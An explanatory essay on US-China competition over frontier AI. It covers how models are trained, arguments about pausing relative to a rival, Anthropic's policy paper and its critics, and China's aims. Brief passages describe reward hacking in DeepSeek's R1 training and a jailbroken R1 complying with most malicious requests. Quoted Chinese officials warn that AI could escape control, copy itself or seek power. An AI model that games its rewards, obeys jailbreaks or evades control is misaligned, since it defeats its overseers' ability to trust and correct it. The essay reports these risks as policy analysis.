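# US-China competition over frontier AI, and how a leading power should weigh its rival's behaviour

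## What are the United States and China competing over?

American and Chinese companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence models, and both governments treat those models as a source of national power. The American companies are ahead, by months according to most estimates. The leading country has to decide how fast to keep building, what to withhold from its rival and what to negotiate with it, and each decision depends partly on what the rival is doing.

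Both governments describe the contest in sweeping terms that leave unclear what they are racing towards. In its national strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance". In 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set a goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of its plan.

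### Three contests under one name

People mean many things by "the AI race." Lennart Heim, a policy researcher interviewed in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), lists putting AI to work in the economy, building robots and creating AI with human-like general intelligence. For national policy, it helps to separate the contests over capability, economic use and military use.

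The contest over capability is about who can build the best model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies can make one. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Washington regards the lead as critical because whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily, economically and technologically for years.

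The best model may not be the one that spreads furthest through the economy. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98% of customers a difference of 1 or 2% in knowledge is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. His figures look more like rhetoric than measurement, but his reasoning is sound. A firm that wants its invoices sorted will buy the cheapest model that can sort them. Chinese models are already common in Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices. Revenue figures are less favourable to China. In September 2025 Alibaba's cloud division, which develops one of China's best model families but also has much other business, was taking in $22 billion a year. Ostrovsky treats that as the most Alibaba could be earning from its models. Two months later OpenAI, a much younger company that works only on AI, had passed $20 billion.

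The two countries are also competing over military uses of AI. When the US government restricted chip sales to China in 2022, the reasons it gave were mostly military. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using such chips to produce advanced weapons, speed up military planning and logistics, and improve its autonomous military systems. But much military AI is far from the frontier. A drone can recognise a truck with a small specialised model on board, and how well an army buys, tests and trains with such systems probably matters more than who has the best chatbot.

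Official documents combine these aims. The Action Plan puts having the most powerful systems, speeding up adoption and bringing AI into the Defense Department under a single heading. In its introduction, the administration writes that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "broad economic and military benefits" (reprinted with commentary in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). The State Council's plan likewise aims for both a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and stronger national defence.

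Success in one of these contests can help in another. Sales pay for chips, and a model that writes good software can write it for an army. But evidence about one contest is weak evidence about another. Low Chinese prices do not show that China is close to the frontier, and the American military may not make good use of the best model even if an American company built it. A policy can also affect one contest more directly than the others. A limit on training new models would directly affect capability, but companies could still sell their existing models and armies could still use them. What follows is mainly about the contest over capability.

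### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Before training, the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts the numbers in two main stages.

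In pre-training, the model receives huge amounts of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more likely. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that K2, K3's predecessor, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, which saves a great deal of processing.

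Even so, training takes an enormous amount of computation. By a common rule of thumb, it requires about six operations per active parameter per token. For K2 that gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a fair rate for a good AI chip of that generation, would need more than 230 years, so developers link thousands of chips together and finish in weeks or months.

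Post-training turns this predictor of text into something useful. R1, from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes taking a pre-trained model and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, the model produced 16 answers to each question. The training program then compared each answer's score, r, with the scores of the whole group:

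advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0 (ignoring a separate reward for correct layout). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the program adjusts the parameters towards whatever produced the right ones.

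Although R1-Zero was given no worked examples of good reasoning at this stage, its accuracy on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer as it came to check its steps and try other approaches. Longer answers take more processing every time someone uses the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, besides training larger models, developers made significant gains over the preceding year from systems that work through intermediate steps in this way. Chips are therefore important for running models as well as for training them.

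### What goes into one

Compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, gets more attention than any other input. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described it to Ostrovsky as "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

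Better algorithms let a company do more with the chips it has. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, meaning that it needs roughly 40% of the compute to do the same work. This is the developer's estimate of its own product, but such gains are a large part of how a company with fewer chips keeps up.

Training data includes more than text from the internet. R1-Zero could learn from mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the answers. Where no such check exists, developers have to make one. DeepSeek, for example, assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe just to train the part of its system that scores responses for safety.

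Researchers matter because they find better methods. China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, according to an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Many of them work in the United States, although the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. A Stanford analysis that Ostrovsky cites found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough had never left China to study or work.

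China's clearest advantage is in energy. It has produced more energy than the United States every year since 2010, and the Trump administration concedes in the Action Plan that American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. But a shortage of any one input can hold back a country that has plenty of the others, and China has been short of chips.

### Five terms

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Moonshot published the weights of K3 on 27 July 2026. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that users can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. News reports often call such models "open-source", though the developer may not release its training data. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps it on computers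 that the company controls and can cut a customer off, but nobody can recall weights once other people have copies.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models, which then did better than the ordinary versions of those models. Companies routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's is contentious. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of sending their models huge numbers of queries to collect the answers, and the Chinese government calls the accusations baseless.

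Export controls are government rules that restrict foreign sales of chips and the machines that make them. Under US rules issued in October 2022, for example, a company needs a licence to send certain components to a supercomputer project in China.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. R1's training offers a small example. For questions with no checkable answer, DeepSeek had a second AI model score the responses for helpfulness. It found that too much training on those scores could lead to "reward hacking", in which a model learns to earn high scores without becoming more helpful, so it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. This fault is a nuisance in a chatbot, but the fear is that it could arise in a far more capable system that acts on its own, and that the developers might not notice in time or might be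 unable to correct it.

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems. For example, Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and faster ones allow more training on the same hardware.

### Main dates

- July 2017: China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030.
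- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and to the equipment for making them.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, which industry watchers called a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese AI, on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration.
- 23 July 2025: The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan.
- May 2026: Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing, and the two governments afterwards set up a Board of Trade.
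- 16 July 2026: Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) described as the largest open-weight language model then available.
- 24 September 2026: Trump received Xi at the White House, where they launched what ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) calls a bilateral dialogue on AI and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) calls a safety channel.
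- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen with their dispute over AI chips still open, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported.

### Who builds the models

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. In July 2026 Moonshot AI ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol above its own K3 in overall performance. All three American companies keep the weights of their leading models private.

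The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, Alibaba with Qwen, and Z.ai with GLM. The phone maker Xiaomi also has a model family, MiMo. Many of the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Graylin told DW that openness lets them enlist programmers all over the world to test and improve their models, and that American chip restrictions have forced them to be more efficient.

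The companies developing frontier AI have investors to satisfy. By July 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot were seeking to list their shares, and Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to do the same. In most arguments about the race, "the United States" and "China" are therefore shorthand for both companies and governments. Governments can restrict chips, fund power stations, block a release or sign an agreement, but company executives make most of the decisions about what to train and when, and they watch domestic rivals as well as foreign ones.

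## Why should a leading power take its rival's AI development into account?

Many people who write about American policy say that the US government, whose companies lead in frontier AI, should take China into account when it sets the pace of development, along with domestic concerns such as what the next models would earn, how safe they seem and what voters will accept. They tend to give all their reasons at once, but there are at least four separate arguments, and because these depend on different facts, one can fail while the others stand.

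### Four arguments for watching the rival

The most common reason is that if the leader holds back alone, it changes who builds the most powerful systems first, but not whether anyone builds them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. This argument is right only if the rival can build such systems, wants to, and will continue whatever the leader does, and if it matters who is first. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk early in 2025 that he expected the rival to continue because no law binds both the United States and China, whereas American companies can all slow down together because one law can bind them.

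At least one engineer in China reasons in much the same way. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year and mourns the loss, but writes that other companies' models would still develop if he slacked off, and that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He may have Chinese competitors in mind as much as American ones. Still, if enough people on each side believe the other will never stop, that belief makes both sides less likely to stop.

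Another argument is that a large enough advantage in AI might let one country defeat or coerce another. The most concrete example comes from *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The argument about force holds only if armies and spies can put a new model to work quickly, the advantage lasts long enough to matter, and the other side has no adequate defence.

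The leading country may also set the norms that others follow. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove that limit. Anthropic also worries about safety norms. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%.

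This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to repression inside China. A government doesn't need the world's best model to read everyone's messages. A year-old model may be good enough, so an American lead would delay this kind of surveillance by about the length of the lead. The argument is stronger for third countries, which can choose whose models and rules to adopt, though the low price of Chinese models also affects that choice.

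Lastly, a leading power might be able to bargain with its lead. Anthropic supports talks with China on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. The reasoning is that a government will concede more if it fears falling further behind. This only works if the leader is willing to trade away some of its lead and the follower believes that it is.

Chinese state media have reacted angrily so far. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that Anthropic had called for tougher measures instead of dialogue. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down, the state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). But editorials are poor evidence of what negotiators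 would accept. The two governments still launched their AI dialogue later that month, so American pressure did not rule out talks. It is unclear whether a wider lead would have won more concessions from Beijing.

### What a rival's speed should change

Each of these arguments makes China's progress a strategic input, meaning a fact about a rival that changes what a decision-maker should do. That does not always mean building faster. If American officials learned that the best Chinese model was three months closer than they had thought, they could push companies to speed up, but they could also guard model weights better, tighten export controls, cut short a planned slowdown, or seek talks with China.

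In January 2025, the opinion article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) called for faster development and strong export controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that these are the two ways to stay ahead, but that faster development, unlike holding the rival back, leaves developers less time to be careful. By September 2026, he wanted American companies to slow down while staying in front. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) attacked the idea two days after the Global Times had called it an attempt to hold China back.

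What the leader should do depends heavily on how the rival would respond. In a hypothetical case, the leader is eight months ahead and is considering a twelve-month pause in training more capable models.

If a leader with an eight-month lead pauses for a year and its rival keeps racing, the rival draws level after eight months and is four months ahead when the leader starts again. The world reaches each new level of capability eight months later than it would have, and the rival gets there first. A seven-month pause would have delayed each level by seven months and left the leader one month ahead. Against such a rival, the leader can slow down for caution's sake only within its lead if it wants to avoid falling behind, so it needs to know accurately how large that lead is. Amodei's plan for democratic countries to slow by no more than the American lead follows this logic.

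A rival that follows the leader's pace gets much of its progress from the leader's published methods, models and outputs. If the leader pauses, this rival also catches up after about eight months, but then it slows because it has nobody left to copy. The leader loses its lead, but the rival doesn't get far in front. If the leader speeds up instead, it gains little, since the rival gets better models to learn from and stays about eight months behind, while both countries reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The leader would do better to make its models harder to copy. Amodei (2026) concedes something similar about companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a careful developer has more influence when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

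If the rival would reciprocate restraint, both sides pause for the same twelve months, then resume with the leader still eight months ahead and an extra year of safety research done. The blogger Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that most people who discuss pausing AI want a mutual pause, so the argument against one-sided restraint does not apply to their main proposal. However, the rival can match only a pause that it can see and believe in, so a leader that slows down in secret will get nothing in return.

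A leading power can lose its lead by trusting a rival that is determined to race, or start a race that neither side wanted by competing with a rival that was willing to cooperate. A real country may also be a mixture, with a cautious government and companies that copy whatever they can. The leader can limit the damage from misjudging its rival by starting with a small step. In this example, a public two-month pause would use up at most a quarter of the lead, whichever kind of rival it faces, and the response might help show which kind it is. Judging which kind China most resembles requires evidence about its aims.

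### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic released its paper on 14 May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Trump was visiting China at the time and that Congress was debating export controls.

Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028. It regards compute as the most important ingredient and thinks the United States and its allies have far more of it. According to one analysis it cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close by smuggling American chips, using chips in foreign data centres and distilling American models through fraudulent accounts. It adds that AI is doing more and more of the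 work of building AI, so whoever has more compute should find better algorithms sooner and extend their lead. Anthropic concludes that if Washington acts now, it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It does not show how it derives this figure from the gap in compute.

In the better scenario, the United States has such a lead, and China doesn't match a breakthrough American model from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, Chinese models are a few months behind, Chinese businesses and state agencies adopt AI faster, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. A lead of a few months is roughly what the United States had when the paper came out, when Anthropic cited estimates of "at least several months". Anthropic is therefore asking for a much larger lead than the current one.

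In its paper, Anthropic recommends that the US government close the gaps in its chip controls, deter and punish distillation, and promote exports of American AI. None of this requires American companies to train models faster. If Chinese companies depend on American models as heavily as Anthropic believes, they are partly followers, and slower American progress would slow them too. One-sided restraint would then be less dangerous than the paper's tone suggests.

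Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that by September, ahead of its share listing, the company was talking of a $30 trillion market and winning the commercial contest with OpenAI. Curbs on distillation would protect its main product from low-cost imitation, and export promotion would help to sell it. But its conduct is not purely self-serving. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that it was the only frontier company to refuse its models to firms majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever those firms are based, which presumably loses it customers. Nvidia, which makes its money by selling chips, also has an interest when it argues that selling fewer of them to China creates more customers for Huawei. Because there are interested parties on both sides, each premise needs to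 be checked separately.

### Ding's charge of dogma

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, did some of that checking about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares Anthropic to a church that holds its beliefs on faith and identifies seven assumptions that he considers unfounded.

Ding's first argument is about the deadline. He has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says he has consistently heard that human-level AI is two years away. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 his company was writing about 2028, but a delay of a year or so is weak evidence that transformative AI is not coming. One of Ding's readers replied that he was dismissing the possibility of very rapid progress, and later events support the reader. From about the summer of 2026 AI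 advanced drastically faster, as Amodei wrote in September, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI.

Ding is more convincing about how slowly new capabilities spread. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies in ChinAI, drawing on his research on earlier general-purpose technologies, that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, even this small team spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and an army would have far more reorganising to do.

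The Firefox case is the best answer to Ding. A model that finds vulnerabilities needs no new factories and few new habits, and it was useful within a month. So the speed of adoption probably varies by use, with cyber operations among the fastest and supply lines among the slowest. Even in cyber operations, the attacker may not gain the most. Ding points out that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also found that many of its systems were already fairly well hardened.

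Ding and Amodei disagree mainly about when AI will matter most. Ding warns that export controls may push China to build an independent chip industry, and that this matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to affect national power. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China probably will catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that the contest would be decided by 2030 at the latest, making that span "almost irrelevant". A government that isn't sure who is right should consider the long-term risk of controls as well as their short-term benefit, though AI's recent acceleration is a reason to give the short term more weight.

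Ding also objects in ChinAI that two scenarios are too few. China could catch up with the US in models but still use them poorly, since its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. The two national systems also overlap, as the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese Kimi model. Anthropic reasonably calls its scenarios illustrations, but it leaves out the middle case that looks most likely, in which the American lead stays at several months and neither country dominates.

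Some of his other points are weaker. He lists China's dependence on distillation among the unfounded assumptions. He responds that broad rules against distillation could hurt American AI, and that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of book piracy is badly placed to complain. Neither point shows that the dependence is small. If it were small, China could advance without American models to copy, and a pause by the United States alone would be riskier.

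Anthropic argues that a close race makes developers cut corners on safety, but Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. He adds that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if chips turn out to be useful for verification.

### What would it mean to lead?

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds no account of what "leading in AI" means or how it turns into domination. Having the best model is different from using AI most widely, and in his view the lead that matters is a specific difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other. It would be serious if Chinese systems could attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could neither stop the attack nor recover from it, whereas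 moving up one place in a ranking would not be. Drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and a way to reach the battlefield, none of which a better model directly supplies.

Defenders of the argument can explain some of the steps from a lead in AI to domination of a rival. Anthropic expects frontier AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in models widens into a lead in other technologies. It describes the contest as a continuing struggle for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. A lead could also plausibly allow coercion through software. For example, one side might have sole use of a much better hacking system for a year, find weaknesses in the other's power grid, and make that known. But the victim might patch the holes or threaten to retaliate by other means, and one successful threat falls far short of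 dominating a nuclear-armed country. There is therefore a good case that a lead in AI could give a temporary and dangerous advantage in particular fields, but the claim that it would bring general domination is still mostly assertion. A cautious government might still act on that claim, because by the time anyone could demonstrate such domination, it would be too late to prevent it.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey their governments. This is unfair to the passage Bauschard quotes, where Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk misalignment and treats military domination as the danger if they avoid it. But the criticism does reveal a weakness in the argument against one-sided restraint. If American developers might also lose control of their systems,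 it matters less which country builds them first. Bauschard warns, too, that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act.

### The rival as an argument against rules at home

Some critics think the talk of China is mostly about domestic regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote an essay opposing safety regulation in which he called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects many more cases in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state laws on AI could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to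 override state laws that affect frontier models. Abiri calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight would.

He finds a milder version in Beijing, which dropped blanket licensing from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. His title refers to this pattern, in which each country cites the other as a reason to regulate less and both end up more exposed.

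Abiri argues that the belief makes sense only if a burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, if regulation really does slow companies much, and if arriving first brings more security than rushing takes away. He cites the shrinking gap on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. This gap in performance does not show how many months behind China was. Gaps in scores also shrink when models approach the top marks on a test, as they have on some of the other tests he cites. Anthropic would add that the lead is short because the controls are not fully effective. A short lead can support either side, because it justifies less sacrifice but a small delay is enough to lose it.

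Abiri's best evidence on whether rules slow companies down concerns China. China has required security assessments of public generative AI services since 2023, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for clearance, though American officials often talk as if Chinese companies faced no rules. His evidence that regulation can speed companies up is weaker. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms, and a British scheme for testing financial products brought firms to market 40% faster than the usual procedure. Both cases compare better regulation with worse, so they don't show that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones, and Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be very expensive. Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten is more relevant. He reckons that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race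 with China by perhaps 1 to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute.

Abiri's last point is that if a lead lasts only months, the country accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit, and that nobody can recall a misaligned system that has escaped control. This is a persuasive case against removing safeguards altogether, but it does not settle what to do about a rule that would slow the most careful developers while a less careful rival carried on.

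The fairest reply to Abiri is that competition with China is sometimes a good argument against a particular rule. Early in 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to say that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down with legislation, though he hoped that export controls would still create room for safety. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was proposing legislation himself, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. The choice should depend on how many months a rule would delay the leader and how many months ahead the leader is. A two-week safety test before release causes very little delay, because the developer can train its next model in the meantime. But a limit on training directly shortens the lead, so the leader has to consider its rival's likely response when deciding on that kind of rule.

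## What is China trying to do, and how well can outsiders tell?

Most public evidence suggests that China's government mainly wants to use AI to improve its economy, public services and armed forces, while several leading Chinese developers want to build systems that match or surpass people. The government could adopt the developers' goal at short notice, so American officials have to judge both what Beijing wants now and how easily that could change.

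Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than any person at such work. A government that expected superintelligence to decide which country dominates would have reason to race regardless of what the United States did. A government that wanted AI to improve factories and hospitals could manage with models several months behind the best, and would lose less by agreeing to slow down.

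### Factories before superintelligence

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many industries and are not trying to achieve AGI. He cited the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" programme, which is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research, education and government services. When the State Council launched AI Plus in August 2025, its headline targets were for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, which China could achieve without ever having the world's best model.

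According to Chan, Chinese companies have followed similar priorities, working to make models cheap to run, get people to adopt them and put them into machines. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots.

*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, explains how this could put China in the lead. In the first loop, Chinese companies publish their models' weights and charge little for access, so more developers use and improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. In the second loop, companies put cheap models into factories, warehouses and robots, which produce data for training better models. Beijing encourages this by letting companies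 count data as an asset on their balance sheets. Luong argues that American chip controls, which target the training of frontier models, do little to stop the second loop.

Good evidence supports the first loop, since anyone can count downloads and variants. The second loop is closer to a forecast. Luong writes only that industrial data "may compound" into an advantage, and it is not clear that data about welding seams would help a model do AI research.

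Translation causes some of the disagreement over what China wants. Chinese documents use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence". Luong explains that in official use it means broadly capable AI that can serve many industries, without any claim that it equals human intelligence. An American who finds "AGI" in a translated Chinese plan may therefore mistake a goal of broadly useful AI for a goal of human-level AI. But engineers at DeepSeek may use the term to mean what engineers at OpenAI mean by AGI.

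In 2025, China was also not spending like a country that expected the winner in AI to take everything. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI-related capital investments that year, while China's main cloud companies made less than $40 billion. Even a separate, higher estimate for China was $98 billion.

Luong leaves open whether China prefers its approach or adopted it because it could not buy the chips. *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (Yang Jianlei, 2026), published in a Party journal, describes AI as a new tool of production and warns that mistaking it for another kind of mind could lead to strategic errors. Yang also complains that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, and hopes outside pressure will cure the country of its reliance on the Western habit of piling up compute and electricity. Yang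 seems to be presenting a shortage as an advantage. If so, China's aims could grow as it gets more chips, and American officials will learn more from how it uses those chips than from what it says while it is short of them.

### What the developers want

Chan says DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further at the company's annual conference in September 2025, calling AGI a starting point and superintelligence the eventual goal. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

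The blogger's impression is that Chinese AI companies are coming to believe in AGI but don't yet take superintelligence seriously. Wu's speech is a counterexample, at least in words, though executives who need to attract investors and researchers have a reason to sound ambitious. Superintelligence is a familiar idea in Chinese universities too. Fudan University published a report by Yang Qingfeng (2026), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence). A company that succeeds in automating AI research will be in a race towards much more powerful systems whether or not its executives talk about superintelligence.

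The state also spends heavily on AI. Chan describes a $138 billion national venture capital fund, with robotics among its main targets, and compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project. Luong adds that three provinces and regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half. Outsiders cannot tell from this spending which goal China has, because it would need the chips and power stations both to put AI into every factory and to build superintelligence.

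Military interest is just as ambiguous. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack, but most of those uses don't require superintelligence. Cyber operations are the exception, because having the best model may matter a great deal there. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A minister who believes this has a reason to want a Chinese equivalent, so fear of American models could draw Beijing into a race for the frontier even if it never set out to win one.

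National pride is also a motive. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) lists the rankings in which Kimi K3 and other Chinese models beat American ones and celebrates the narrowing gap. Those rankings would matter little to readers who cared only about using AI in factories.

China currently looks most like the follower among the three kinds of rival described earlier. It wants to stay near the frontier and stop depending on foreign suppliers, and it is not staking everything on reaching superintelligence first. This judgement is tentative, because a country racing as hard as it could would behave in much the same way if it were short of chips.

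### A warning in the Party's journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually stark warning about AI. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers interpret the phrase translated here as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

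The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan writes more about deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries, and also accuses "certain countries" of imposing successive rounds of export controls and of forming small clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan proposes better monitoring tools and firm red lines, but also room for industry to experiment, and does not call for a slowdown. Qing Yuan recommends that governments begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

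This is a modest answer to a threat to human survival. Qing Yuan would defend it by saying that great powers trust each other too little for anything bolder, and that small projects might build some trust. Still, the essay offers no Chinese support for a pause.

Chinese officials had raised the idea before. The Straits Times traces it to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Its drafters said they could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". In May 2026 it issued joint guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should always remain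 under human control. The *Qiushi* essay fits a trend of at least two years, which makes it more credible than a sudden change of view would be. On 27 November the journal's website repeated the passage in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so its editors were evidently comfortable with it, though journals routinely promote their own articles.

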